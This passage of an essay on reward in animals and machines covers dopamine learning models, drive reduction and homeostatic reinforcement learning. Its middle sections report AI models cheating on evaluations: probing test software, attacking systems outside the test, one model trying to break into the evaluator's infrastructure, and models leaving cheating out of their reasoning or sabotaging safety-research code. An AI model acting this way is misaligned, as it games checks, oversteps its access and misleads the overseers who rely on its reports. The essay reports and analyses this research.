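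The test also leaves room for judgement about what counts as a change of policy. When a slime mould shifts towards whichever arm has yielded more food, we could describe this as adaptation within its own lifetime or equally as one fixed rule, "go where the food has been", applied to different inputs. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary, and consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

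### Why an organism might store values

Neither test requires a system to contain anything like a utility. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, asks when natural selection would favour organisms that contain something like one. By preferences he means internal states that represent the expected value of actions or situations, whether or not the organism is conscious of them.

His argument starts from the competing uses of an animal's body. The same legs can take it to water, to food or away from a predator, but only one at a time. The gains from acting come in different forms, such as calories, water and mates, and so do the losses. No single physical quantity can measure them all, because sometimes calories are scarce and sometimes water or time is. An animal that represents all these gains on one abstract scale can compare them and act more efficiently.

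Spurrett expects preferences on such a scale to evolve only when body parts have competing uses, the relevant needs and opportunities are hard to read from simple cues, and the benefits outweigh the resources the machinery requires. A car's airbag, for example, has one use, so its sensor can trigger it directly. Sea slugs will eat almost anything, including eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, so they don't need to assign their own eggs a low value.

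Fixed priorities require fewer resources, but an animal that always puts one need above another cannot give up a little of the first for a lot of the second. Spurrett expects real organisms to compromise by having preferences that cover only some choices and are often inaccurate. Inconsistent choices are therefore compatible with his view that the values are real.

*E. coli* would gain little from preferences in this sense. Its circuit combines many chemicals into one signal, but the signal only makes a tumble more or less likely, and the cell does not compare the values of different actions. The slime mould is a harder case. Food and light both affect the flow of its protoplasm, which could serve as a crude common scale. Spurrett also regards the ability to learn from reward as a diagnostic sign of preferences, and he cites evidence of it in bees, crabs and cephalopods. The mould's choice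 between two arms resembles such learning, but it may depend only on where the protoplasm has already flowed.

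## Reward signals in brains and in learning machines

Animals that store values, as Spurrett expects some do, must learn most of them. Reinforcement learning offers a precise account of how they could do so. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that one of its algorithms describes the activity of certain neurons in monkeys that release the chemical messenger dopamine. This match is the main reason for thinking that brains and learning machines use reward in the same way, though researchers now dispute how close it is. Even a perfect match would concern only how an individual learns, and once it has learned, it may pursue something other than reward.

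### Learning from prediction errors

An agent that receives its reward at the end of a series of steps has to work out which earlier steps deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, does this by comparing successive predictions. The agent keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect from each moment. As it moves to the next moment, it computes an error, δ, and uses it to correct the earlier estimate:

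δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

Here r is the reward received on the way, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. A positive error means things are going better than predicted. The agent can learn before reaching the end because it uses V(next) as an estimate of the rewards still to come.

Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable time and, after a short pause, an animal gets food with a reward of 1. Let α be ½ and γ be 1, and let all estimates start at 0. The estimate before the tone stays at 0 because nothing signals when the tone will come.

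| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the pause starts | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial the food is a complete surprise, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial the pause is better than the animal expected from the tone, so the value of the tone rises to 0.25. The food now causes an error of only 0.5. By the tenth trial nearly all the error comes at the tone. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error when it was due is about −1.

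The same rule explains a result called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that experimenters later add to the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

In one of the experiments that Schultz and colleagues discuss, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey got its juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below the usual rate when the juice would have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. These three patterns correspond to the first row of the table, the last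 row, and the trial with no food.

The neurons responded the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, so the signal does not indicate what the reward is. It does not measure the reward's value either, because a trained monkey still drinks juice that no longer produces a burst of firing.

Experiments that stimulate or silence dopamine neurons suggest that the bursts cause learning, which recordings alone cannot show. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats and stimulated dopamine neurons when the fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, as if the reward had surprised them. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) silenced dopamine neurons as a reward gave way to a cue. The animals then failed to learn what they normally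 learn about a cue that follows a reward. The researchers concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

The prediction-error account is now a family of models. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (2016) compared six versions and found that the model needed both a novelty bonus and an adjustable learning rate to fit the recordings. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) scale the error by bodily need, since the response to salt depends on whether the animal lacks it. These additions may well be correct, but they make the account harder to refute.

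### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn in the opposite direction. When something important happens, such as the arrival of food, the animal looks back for what came before it. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn "how often does a tone come before food?" into "how often does food follow a tone?":

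P(food after tone) = P(tone before food) × (rate of food ÷ rate of tones)

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones in an hour and gets food 10 times, always after a tone. The backward probability, that a tone came before a given food delivery, is 1. Multiplying it by the ratio of the food rate to the tone rate, ½, gives the probability that food follows a tone, which is also ½. On this account, dopamine indicates whether an event's cause is worth learning.

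Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from many dopamine neurons, and designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew in every mouse as the drops continued, whereas a prediction error should start high and decline slightly, because the first drops should be the most surprising. The mice licked up the sugar water at a high rate from the first drop, so they did not need to discover that it was good.

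Other tests used a tone that came three seconds before the sugar. When the experimenters lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not shrink, even though later rewards should count for less. When the sugar stopped coming, the response to the tone persisted long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation. In another test, a second tone sometimes sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the sugar signaled by the first. A standard temporal-difference model treats the second tone as a new trial and the first reward as missed, so it predicts a negative error, but the dopamine response was positive.

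This last result is evidence against one way of dividing time into states more than against the update rule, because a model that tracked both pending rewards would not make the same mistake. The growing response to random sugar is harder to explain by changing the states.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) describes and disputes the main defence of prediction errors, an experiment by Lechen Qian and colleagues. Mice learned that a cue predicts a reward, and then got extra rewards between trials. Some mice got the extra rewards without warning, while others got them after a second cue. The response to the original cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning, as it should in a forward-looking learner. If rewards come without warning, the mouse can expect them at any time, so the original cue raises its expectation less. If the extra rewards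 follow a second cue, the mouse still expects little when there is no cue. A learner that looks back from rewards should treat the two cases alike, because in both many rewards have come without the original cue.

The critics reply that the mice may have treated the two cues as one. If 10 rewards follow the first cue and 10 follow the second, the first cue precedes only half the rewards, but one cue or the other precedes all of them, which would protect the association. This explanation is possible, but it was made after the fact. If it is right, the protection should weaken when the two cues are very different, such as a tone and a smell.

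*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Jeong's, reports a result that standard models did not predict. Mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute took 94 trials on average to start licking in anticipation, while mice that had one trial every ten minutes took 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half, so the first group's extra trials did not make it learn any sooner. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

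The rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes. With gaps of an hour, the mice needed 3.6 trials to learn, although the rule predicted 1.3. Giving mice only six trials a day at one-minute intervals did not speed up their learning per trial, so the effect doesn't come from having fewer rewards each day.

A backward-looking learner that updates only when a reward arrives would produce this pattern, because when rewards are rare it has to learn more from each one to cover the same stretch of the past. The temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not fit. But when they made its learning rate proportional to the gap between rewards, it nearly matched the mice's behaviour, though not their dopamine responses. The result is strong evidence against a fixed learning rate but weaker evidence against learning from errors. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by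 temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) instead links learning and dopamine to how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose a model in which dopamine has another role, determining how much a mouse learns from each trial. A separate signal determines whether the mouse does more or less of what it has just done. The mice learn to collect sweetened water quickly through policy learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour directly, rather than value learning, in which it estimates future reward and uses the estimate to choose.

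Their main experiment distinguishes trials in which the mouse licks before the water arrives from trials in which it doesn't. A mouse that licks early is already doing about as well as it can, so it is more likely to score below its expectation than above it. Suppose it expects a score of 0.9 and gets 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.2, its tendency to lick falls by 0.02, and with a rate of 0.4, it falls by 0.04. Extra dopamine on these trials should therefore reduce licking if dopamine sets the learning rate, but increase it if dopamine reinforces whatever the mouse has just done.

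Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons just enough to double the natural response. Mice stimulated on trials when they had licked early ended up licking less than mice stimulated on the other trials. With much stronger and longer stimulation, the effect reversed and the mice licked more. The groups had only four to six mice each, but the reversal suggests that some of the causal evidence for prediction errors might reflect effects dopamine does not normally have, because many older experiments used stimulation well above natural levels.

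No single account explains all of these results, but in each account a burst of dopamine changes what the animal learns. The burst does not represent how much the juice in front of the animal is worth, so if brains store such values, they must do so elsewhere.

### Whether choosing requires stored values

The best-known candidates are neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006. In their experiment, monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the offered juices. Others tracked the value of whichever option the monkey chose, so if a monkey was indifferent between one drop of one juice and three drops of the other, these neurons would respond equally to either choice. This activity did not depend on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes. In 2020, a group that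 included Padoa-Schioppa shifted monkeys' choices by passing electric current through this region.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain need not have a common scale of value, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. A monkey that is about to get a juice it likes also pays more attention, becomes more aroused and expects a certain taste, so a neuron that responds to any of these will appear to respond to value. People seem to make many choices using rules of thumb that never put the options on a single scale. Hayden and Niv also point out that an animal can learn what to do without learning what anything is worth.

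A simple policy learner shows how. It keeps a number for each of two keys, called a preference, and pecks a key more often when its preference is higher. After each peck, it changes the preference for that key by

α × r × (1 − p)

where p is the probability with which it chose the key. The other key's preference changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With α at 1 and even chances to begin with, one reward of 1 raises the probability of pecking the same key from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.82. If the rewards continue, the preference keeps growing even though each peck still pays 1. The number is therefore not an estimate of the reward, yet the bird reliably pecks the key that pays.

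The juice experiments are strong evidence that trained monkeys have neurons that compare two juices on one scale, especially since stimulation can change the choice. But these monkeys had made thousands of similar choices, and the evidence for a scale that also covers food, safety and company is much weaker. Coddington's mice are better described as policy learners, so Hayden and Niv's alternative is realistic for at least some learned behaviour.

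### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates two things that people usually combine when they call something a reward. He uses "wanting" for the pull that makes an animal approach and work for something, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. He measures liking by recording facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

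Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine left in the relevant regions would not feed themselves, but their faces reacted normally to sugar. In a 2003 experiment, mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no more liking for it. Opioids injected into a small part of the nucleus accumbens do increase liking. So dopamine seems to matter far more for wanting than for liking.

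Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, found a related split in rats between seeking a reward in response to a cue and going to collect it. Yawata, Shikano and colleagues (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*, report that mice released dopamine before an unpleasant stimulus they were seeking, which would be odd if dopamine signaled pleasure.

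Berridge's theory that bursts of dopamine make a cue attractive is less certain. *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* (2015) tested mice whose dopamine neurons lacked a receptor that contributes to these bursts. The mice were worse at learning to act for a reward, but they responded to cues as usual. This suggests that the bursts support learning rather than make cues attractive, although, according to the paper, the bursts may not have disappeared completely.

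### Fitness, reward and what the individual pursues

Three things that ordinary talk of reward runs together can now come apart, and each has a rough counterpart in a machine.

| | In an animal | In a language model trained on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the reward system | Fitness | The developer's aims |
| What trains the individual | Signals that sweetness, warmth and so on set off | A score, such as the share of tests passed |
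| What the trained individual pursues | Sugar, or a lever it has learned to press | Working code, passed tests or something else |

Rats that are able to stimulate their own brains can pursue reward at the expense of fitness. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will repeatedly press a lever to send current through an electrode in certain parts of the brain. Pathways connected with dopamine neurons are among the most effective sites, and Schultz and colleagues note that rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex. In a 1965 experiment, some rats that could feed for only an hour a day spent the hour on stimulation and starved. In the wild, the reward signal normally comes with food or a mate, so there was no selection pressure for protection against artificial stimulation.

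Supernormal stimuli are exaggerated versions of a natural cue that attract an animal more than the real thing does. Niko Tinbergen showed that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Males of one Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a very large female. These responses show how poorly a cue can track fitness, but because they are mostly unlearned, they provide little evidence about learning from reward.

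An animal can also come to pursue something other than its reward. In experiments in the 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with illness. Rats that had been trained only briefly then pressed less, so they had been pressing to get the sugar. Rats that had been trained for a long time kept pressing even though they no longer wanted it. In 1961, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a more harmful case. They taught pigs to carry wooden coins to a bank for food, but after some weeks the pigs began to drop the coins and root at them on the way. The pigs became so slow that they did not get enough to eat, although delivering the coins faster would have earned them more food.

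The self-stimulating rat's lever-pressing looks the same whether the rat is pursuing the brain signal or simply has a very strong tendency, built up by the signal, to press this lever.

### Whether reward is what a trained machine pursues

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued that it does not follow that a well-trained machine will want the reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

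Turner argues that a learner need not represent its reward, let alone desire it. In the policy learner that pecks at keys, reward enters the update as a multiplier that makes the last action more or less likely. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button exists, its training has given it no reason to press the button.

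The size of the reward makes no difference until the robot presses the button. Suppose pressing it would bring a reward of 100, but the robot has a one in a million chance of doing so at each step. Over a thousand steps, it has about a 0.1% chance of ever pressing the button. Theorems that guarantee maximum reward typically assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which Turner says no sensible real-world agent would do. He adds that a robot that cares about tidying would avoid the button because it would foresee that pressing it might change what it cares about.

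One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always comes with it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks reward. This is a good reply, but it only shows that training is not guaranteed to produce a reward optimiser. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake.

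Other objections concern the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learners. A program that plans by predicting the reward of each action and taking the best one clearly has predicted reward as its target. In 2023, Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly without planning. Even a network trained this way might learn to plan for reward internally, so the training method alone does not determine whether reward becomes the network's target.

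Turner has since withdrawn one argument, which assumed that an agent would develop other motives before it learned what reward was, as children come to care about friends before they learn about brain chemistry. A language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, so it can already reason "this will score well", and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. In a later essay, Turner therefore considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

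The later essay separates reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the scoring. A model games the specification if it writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, but changing the code that calculates the reward would be tampering with the reward signal. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, gradually encouraged Claude to tamper, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

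This supports his prediction, but a model that wanted a high score could also get it by cheating on the task rather than tampering with the reward signal. Turner admits that nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model cheats for that reason. His prediction counts as wrong only if a model tries to influence the signal, so a model that pursued reward in the more ordinary way, by cheating, could go undetected. By his original behavioural definition, a rat that starves at the stimulation lever would be a reward optimiser, regardless of why it presses.

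### Models that exploit flawed rewards

Whatever their motive, current models often exploit flaws in how people score them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which models must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test, and probing the testing software for the answer.

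In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. The US standards agency NIST has also documented agents solving test problems with information they were not meant to have, which it calls solution contamination.

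More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often in AISI's tests, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal. The security company Gray Swan (2026) found much larger differences between models in December 2026. Its benchmark gives AI agents 25 scenarios in which they can score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates of cheating were:

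| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. If it meets 100 such opportunities and has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 55%. But the scenarios are designed to offer a way to cheat, so these percentages don't apply to tasks in general.

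Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that models often learn to cheat in training, where passing a check earns a reward whether or not they have done the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and also began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other bad behavior, though the model still cheated. What a model learns from a rewarded action can therefore depend on how the training presents that action.

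These tests do not normally update the model, so a model that cheats in them gets no reward for it. Similarly, the overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever after it no longer wants the sugar. The cheating is good evidence that training on flawed scores produces lasting tendencies that the developer did not intend. But a model that had learned to value passing tests would also cheat, so the cheating is poor evidence that models pursue reward itself.

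### What a genome cannot specify

The parallel between evolution and a developer is weakest in how each determines what is rewarded. An animal learns most of its concepts after birth, and the cells that represent "my sister's children" will differ from one brain to the next. A genome cannot attach reward directly to such a concept because it cannot specify which cells will represent it. It can only use signals whose wiring it helps to lay down in advance, such as sweetness, warmth or pain, and learning must connect these with the rest of the world. Turner made this argument in another essay in 2022.

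The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle in slides from 2026. Whatever plays the role of reward in us has to be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, but it is also supposed to be what we ultimately try to achieve. Few people would say that sweetness and warmth are their ultimate goals. If the innate signal only trains us, and our goals result from that training, then the reward doesn't also have to be what we ultimately try to achieve.

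A developer can base reward on learned concepts such as honesty, which a genome cannot do. People or other models can judge whether an answer is honest or a program does what the user wanted, and the developer can use their judgments as reward. A developer can also examine a model's internal activity, test it in new situations, and retrain it before anyone uses it. Natural selection has no such foresight and depends only on which animals leave descendants.

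But a judge's verdict is still a substitute for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to satisfy the judge instead. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and warns that this model may have missed some. If a developer used such a monitor to penalise cheating during training, any cheating it missed could still earn reward.

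## Reward computed from bodily need

Animals find food more rewarding when they are hungry, and a rat can find strong salt water disgusting one day and eagerly drink it the next. If sweetness were always equally rewarding, a rat would keep eating sweet food long after it had had enough. Most models of reinforcement learning take the reward as given, so they don't explain why it changes. According to an older theory, things are rewarding to the extent that they reduce a bodily need, so their reward changes as the need does. Psychologists largely gave up the original version of this theory, but a mathematical version from 2014 combines it with reinforcement learning and answers some of the old objections.

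### Hull's drive reduction

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull published a theory that a need for food or water creates a drive, an unpleasant state that pushes the animal to act, and that any action that reduces the drive becomes a stronger habit. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* explains that Hull multiplied habit strength by drive to get the tendency to respond. A well-trained rat that isn't hungry should therefore not press its lever, because the product is zero.

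Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes how drive-reduction theory lost favour. In the 1960s, researchers found that rats would work to switch on brain electrodes that could also make them start eating, drinking or mating. This counted against the theory, because if reward is a reduction in drive, anything that makes a rat hungrier should be a punishment.

The results of experiments that bypassed the mouth were just as hard for Hull's theory to explain. In some studies, rats would not press a bar to pump food directly into their stomachs. In others they did, but got only about 30% of their normal calories that way. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go straight into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein went on eating their usual meals and became obese.

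Most researchers moved to incentive theories, in which hunger makes food more attractive instead of driving the animal to escape discomfort. For example, rats do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue that accompanied food when they were hungry can later make them eat when they are full.

Hull's view still has some support. Mice avoid a flavour they tasted while experimenters stimulated their hunger neurons, which suggests that the stimulation was unpleasant. Mice will also work to switch off neurons that make them drink. However, other experimenters found that mice will work to switch the hunger neurons on, and Berridge suspects that future experiments on the thirst neurons will separate the unpleasantness from the urge to drink.

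### Drive as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, keep Hull's idea that reward is a fall in drive, but define drive as a distance. Homeostasis means keeping internal variables such as temperature or blood sugar within a narrow range, and the set point is the level that regulation aims at. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels, and h₁\*, h₂\* and so on are their set points, the drive is

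D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

and the reward for an outcome is

r = D before − D after

The exponents n and m determine how deviations combine. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal eats 3 units of food.

| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units short of food | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 units short of food | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| At the set point | 0 | 9 | −9 |
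| 6 units short of both food and water | 50.9 | 37.1 | 13.8 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to a full one. If the hungry animal is also thirsty, the meal is about half as rewarding, because it does not relieve the thirst, which is the animal's larger need. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

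These effects require n to be greater than m, and m to be greater than 1. If both exponents are 2, drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. An animal with only one need would then get a reward of 3 from the meal whether it was 6 or 3 units short. If m is 1, each need contributes separately, so thirst has no effect on the reward for food.

The 2014 paper wrongly gives both exponents as 1 for the Euclidean case, which produces the sum of the separate deviations. An animal 3 units short of food and 4 short of water would then be 7 units from its set points, but the straight-line distance is 5. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) correctly gives both exponents as 2. However, it swaps the letters, using m for the exponent inside the brackets and n for the root (printed as r in the formula), so its condition for the effects in the table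 is m > n > 1.

Dopamine neurons respond to food almost at once, but the food takes time to reach the blood. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. Food that goes directly into the stomach is not tasted, so it produces little or no reward. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the brain overestimate its calories.

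Keramati and Gutkin tested this idea against an experiment from 1969. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach. Birds that got the water by mouth switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they were no longer thirsty, while the others never switched. Simulated agents behaved the same way, but Keramati and Gutkin had set the estimated benefit of water delivered to the stomach at zero, which largely guaranteed this result.

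The taste estimate does not answer all of Hull's critics. In this model, an animal's fullness depends on the actual state of its body, so the dogs that received calories through a vein should have eaten less. The electrodes also remain a problem, because if the current makes a rat hungrier by raising its drive, it is a punishment under the formula unless it also acts on the reward system in some other way.

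### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem states that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. For example, D₁ is subtracted once and then added back after multiplication by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

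total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the animal cannot change its starting drive and 1 − γ is positive, the policy with the highest total reward is the one with the lowest discounted sum of later drives. The published proof covers only paths that end at the set point, but this restriction is unnecessary over an infinite horizon if drive is bounded.

Suppose an animal starts 6 units short of food, can eat 3 units per step, and uses no energy. If it eats at once, its drive falls from 36 to 9 to 0. With γ at 0.9, its total reward is 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1. If it waits one step before eating, it gets the same two rewards a step later, and the total is 31.59.

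Without discounting, the sum reduces to the starting drive minus the final drive. The animal then gets 36 whether it eats now or later. It would also get 36 if it first starved until it was 12 units short and then ate enough to recover, because the extra reward for eating more would cancel the punishment for starving. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount the future to stay stable, and offer this as a reason why animals do so.

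This explanation of discounting is unconvincing because the problem arises only if reward is the *change* in drive. A designer could instead set the reward at each step to minus the current drive. Over a fixed period, eating at once would then give a total of −9 and waiting one step would give −45, so the animal should eat at once even without discounting.

The theorem also holds whatever D measures. If D were a bird's distance from its favourite tree, the same algebra would prove that a bird maximising its reward stays near the tree. The theorem proves that the two goals are compatible, but experiments are needed to find out whether animals' rewards depend on bodily need.

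### Anticipation, risk and overeating

Animals sometimes move away from a set point on purpose, which Hull's theory could not explain. In a 1980 experiment, experimenters injected rats every day with alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and gave a distinctive cue before each injection. The rats' temperature dropped a lot on the first day but no longer dropped by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

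Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to warm up before an alcohol injection. Suppose alcohol will lower the temperature by 2 degrees, and drive is the square of the deviation from the set point. An agent that does nothing has a drive of 0 before the injection and 4 after it. An agent that first warms up by 1 degree has a drive of 1 both times. With a discount factor of γ, warming up is better if 1 + γ is less than 4γ, which is true for any γ above 1/3. This improves on Hull's theory. Reinforcement learning also explains why money, or a light that predicts food, can be rewarding without itself reducing any need.

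The model fits attitudes to risk less well. Under the model, an animal that is 6 units short of food gets a reward of 27 from a certain meal of 3 units, but an average reward of only 18 from an even chance of 6 units or nothing, so it should choose the certain meal. In a simulation, agents learned to prefer a place with steady food to one with the same average amount but more variation.

This aversion to risk persists even when a gamble is the only way to survive. The small bird described earlier needs 10 units of food to survive the night and must choose between a certain 8 units and an even chance of 4 or 12. If its set point is 10, the certain 8 leaves a drive of 4, while the gamble leaves an average drive of 20. To minimize drive, the bird would take the 8 units and starve. A different drive function could represent the survival threshold, but it would have to rise less steeply once the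 bird had too little food to survive.

The model only partly fits prospect theory, a well-known description of how people choose among gambles, although Yoshida and colleagues say in their review that it fits. Losses do matter more than gains in the model. An animal that is 6 units short loses 45 in reward if it falls another 3 units behind, but gains only 27 from a meal of 3. However, people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss, while the model's animal would accept a certain loss of 3 units rather than an even chance of losing 6 or nothing, because with the gamble it loses 54 in reward on average. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their drive function does not capture this difference in how people treat risk when facing gains and losses.

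To account for overeating, the model adds a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food. If the drive equals the squared deviation from the set point, a 3-unit meal eaten at the set point has a reward of −9, and a bonus of 12 raises it to 3. The bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal, so here the animal behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher.

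The bonus reproduces overeating because Keramati and Gutkin designed it to. It does not correspond to any need, so an animal that maximises the combined reward no longer minimises its deviation from the original set point. The pleasure of sweet food may well work like this, but if so, bodily need is only one source of reward.

A more distinctive prediction is that a meal becomes less rewarding once it exceeds what the animal needs. An animal that is 3 units short should get a reward of 9 from a meal of 3 units, 0 from a meal of 6, and −27 from a meal of 9. Simpler models multiply the size of the meal by the animal's hunger, so they predict that larger meals are always more rewarding.

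### Wanting salt for the first time

Laboratory food contains so much salt that most rats never run short of it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that experimenters can therefore put a rat into a state of need it has never experienced before.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a certain metal lever came out of the wall, a squirt of salty water would follow. The water was about three times as salty as seawater and went into the rat's mouth through a tube. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled that one.

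After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its solution, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies lose sodium and created an appetite for salt. They then presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it, although salt this strong had only ever tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored a third lever that predicted nothing. After several days of normal sodium levels, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

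A standard temporal-difference learner could not do this. It stores one value for the salt lever, learned from unpleasant experience, and has to taste the salt in the new state before it can correct that value. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show that a small change solves the problem. The learner stores a separate value for each kind of reward and multiplies each by the animal's current need for it:

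V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

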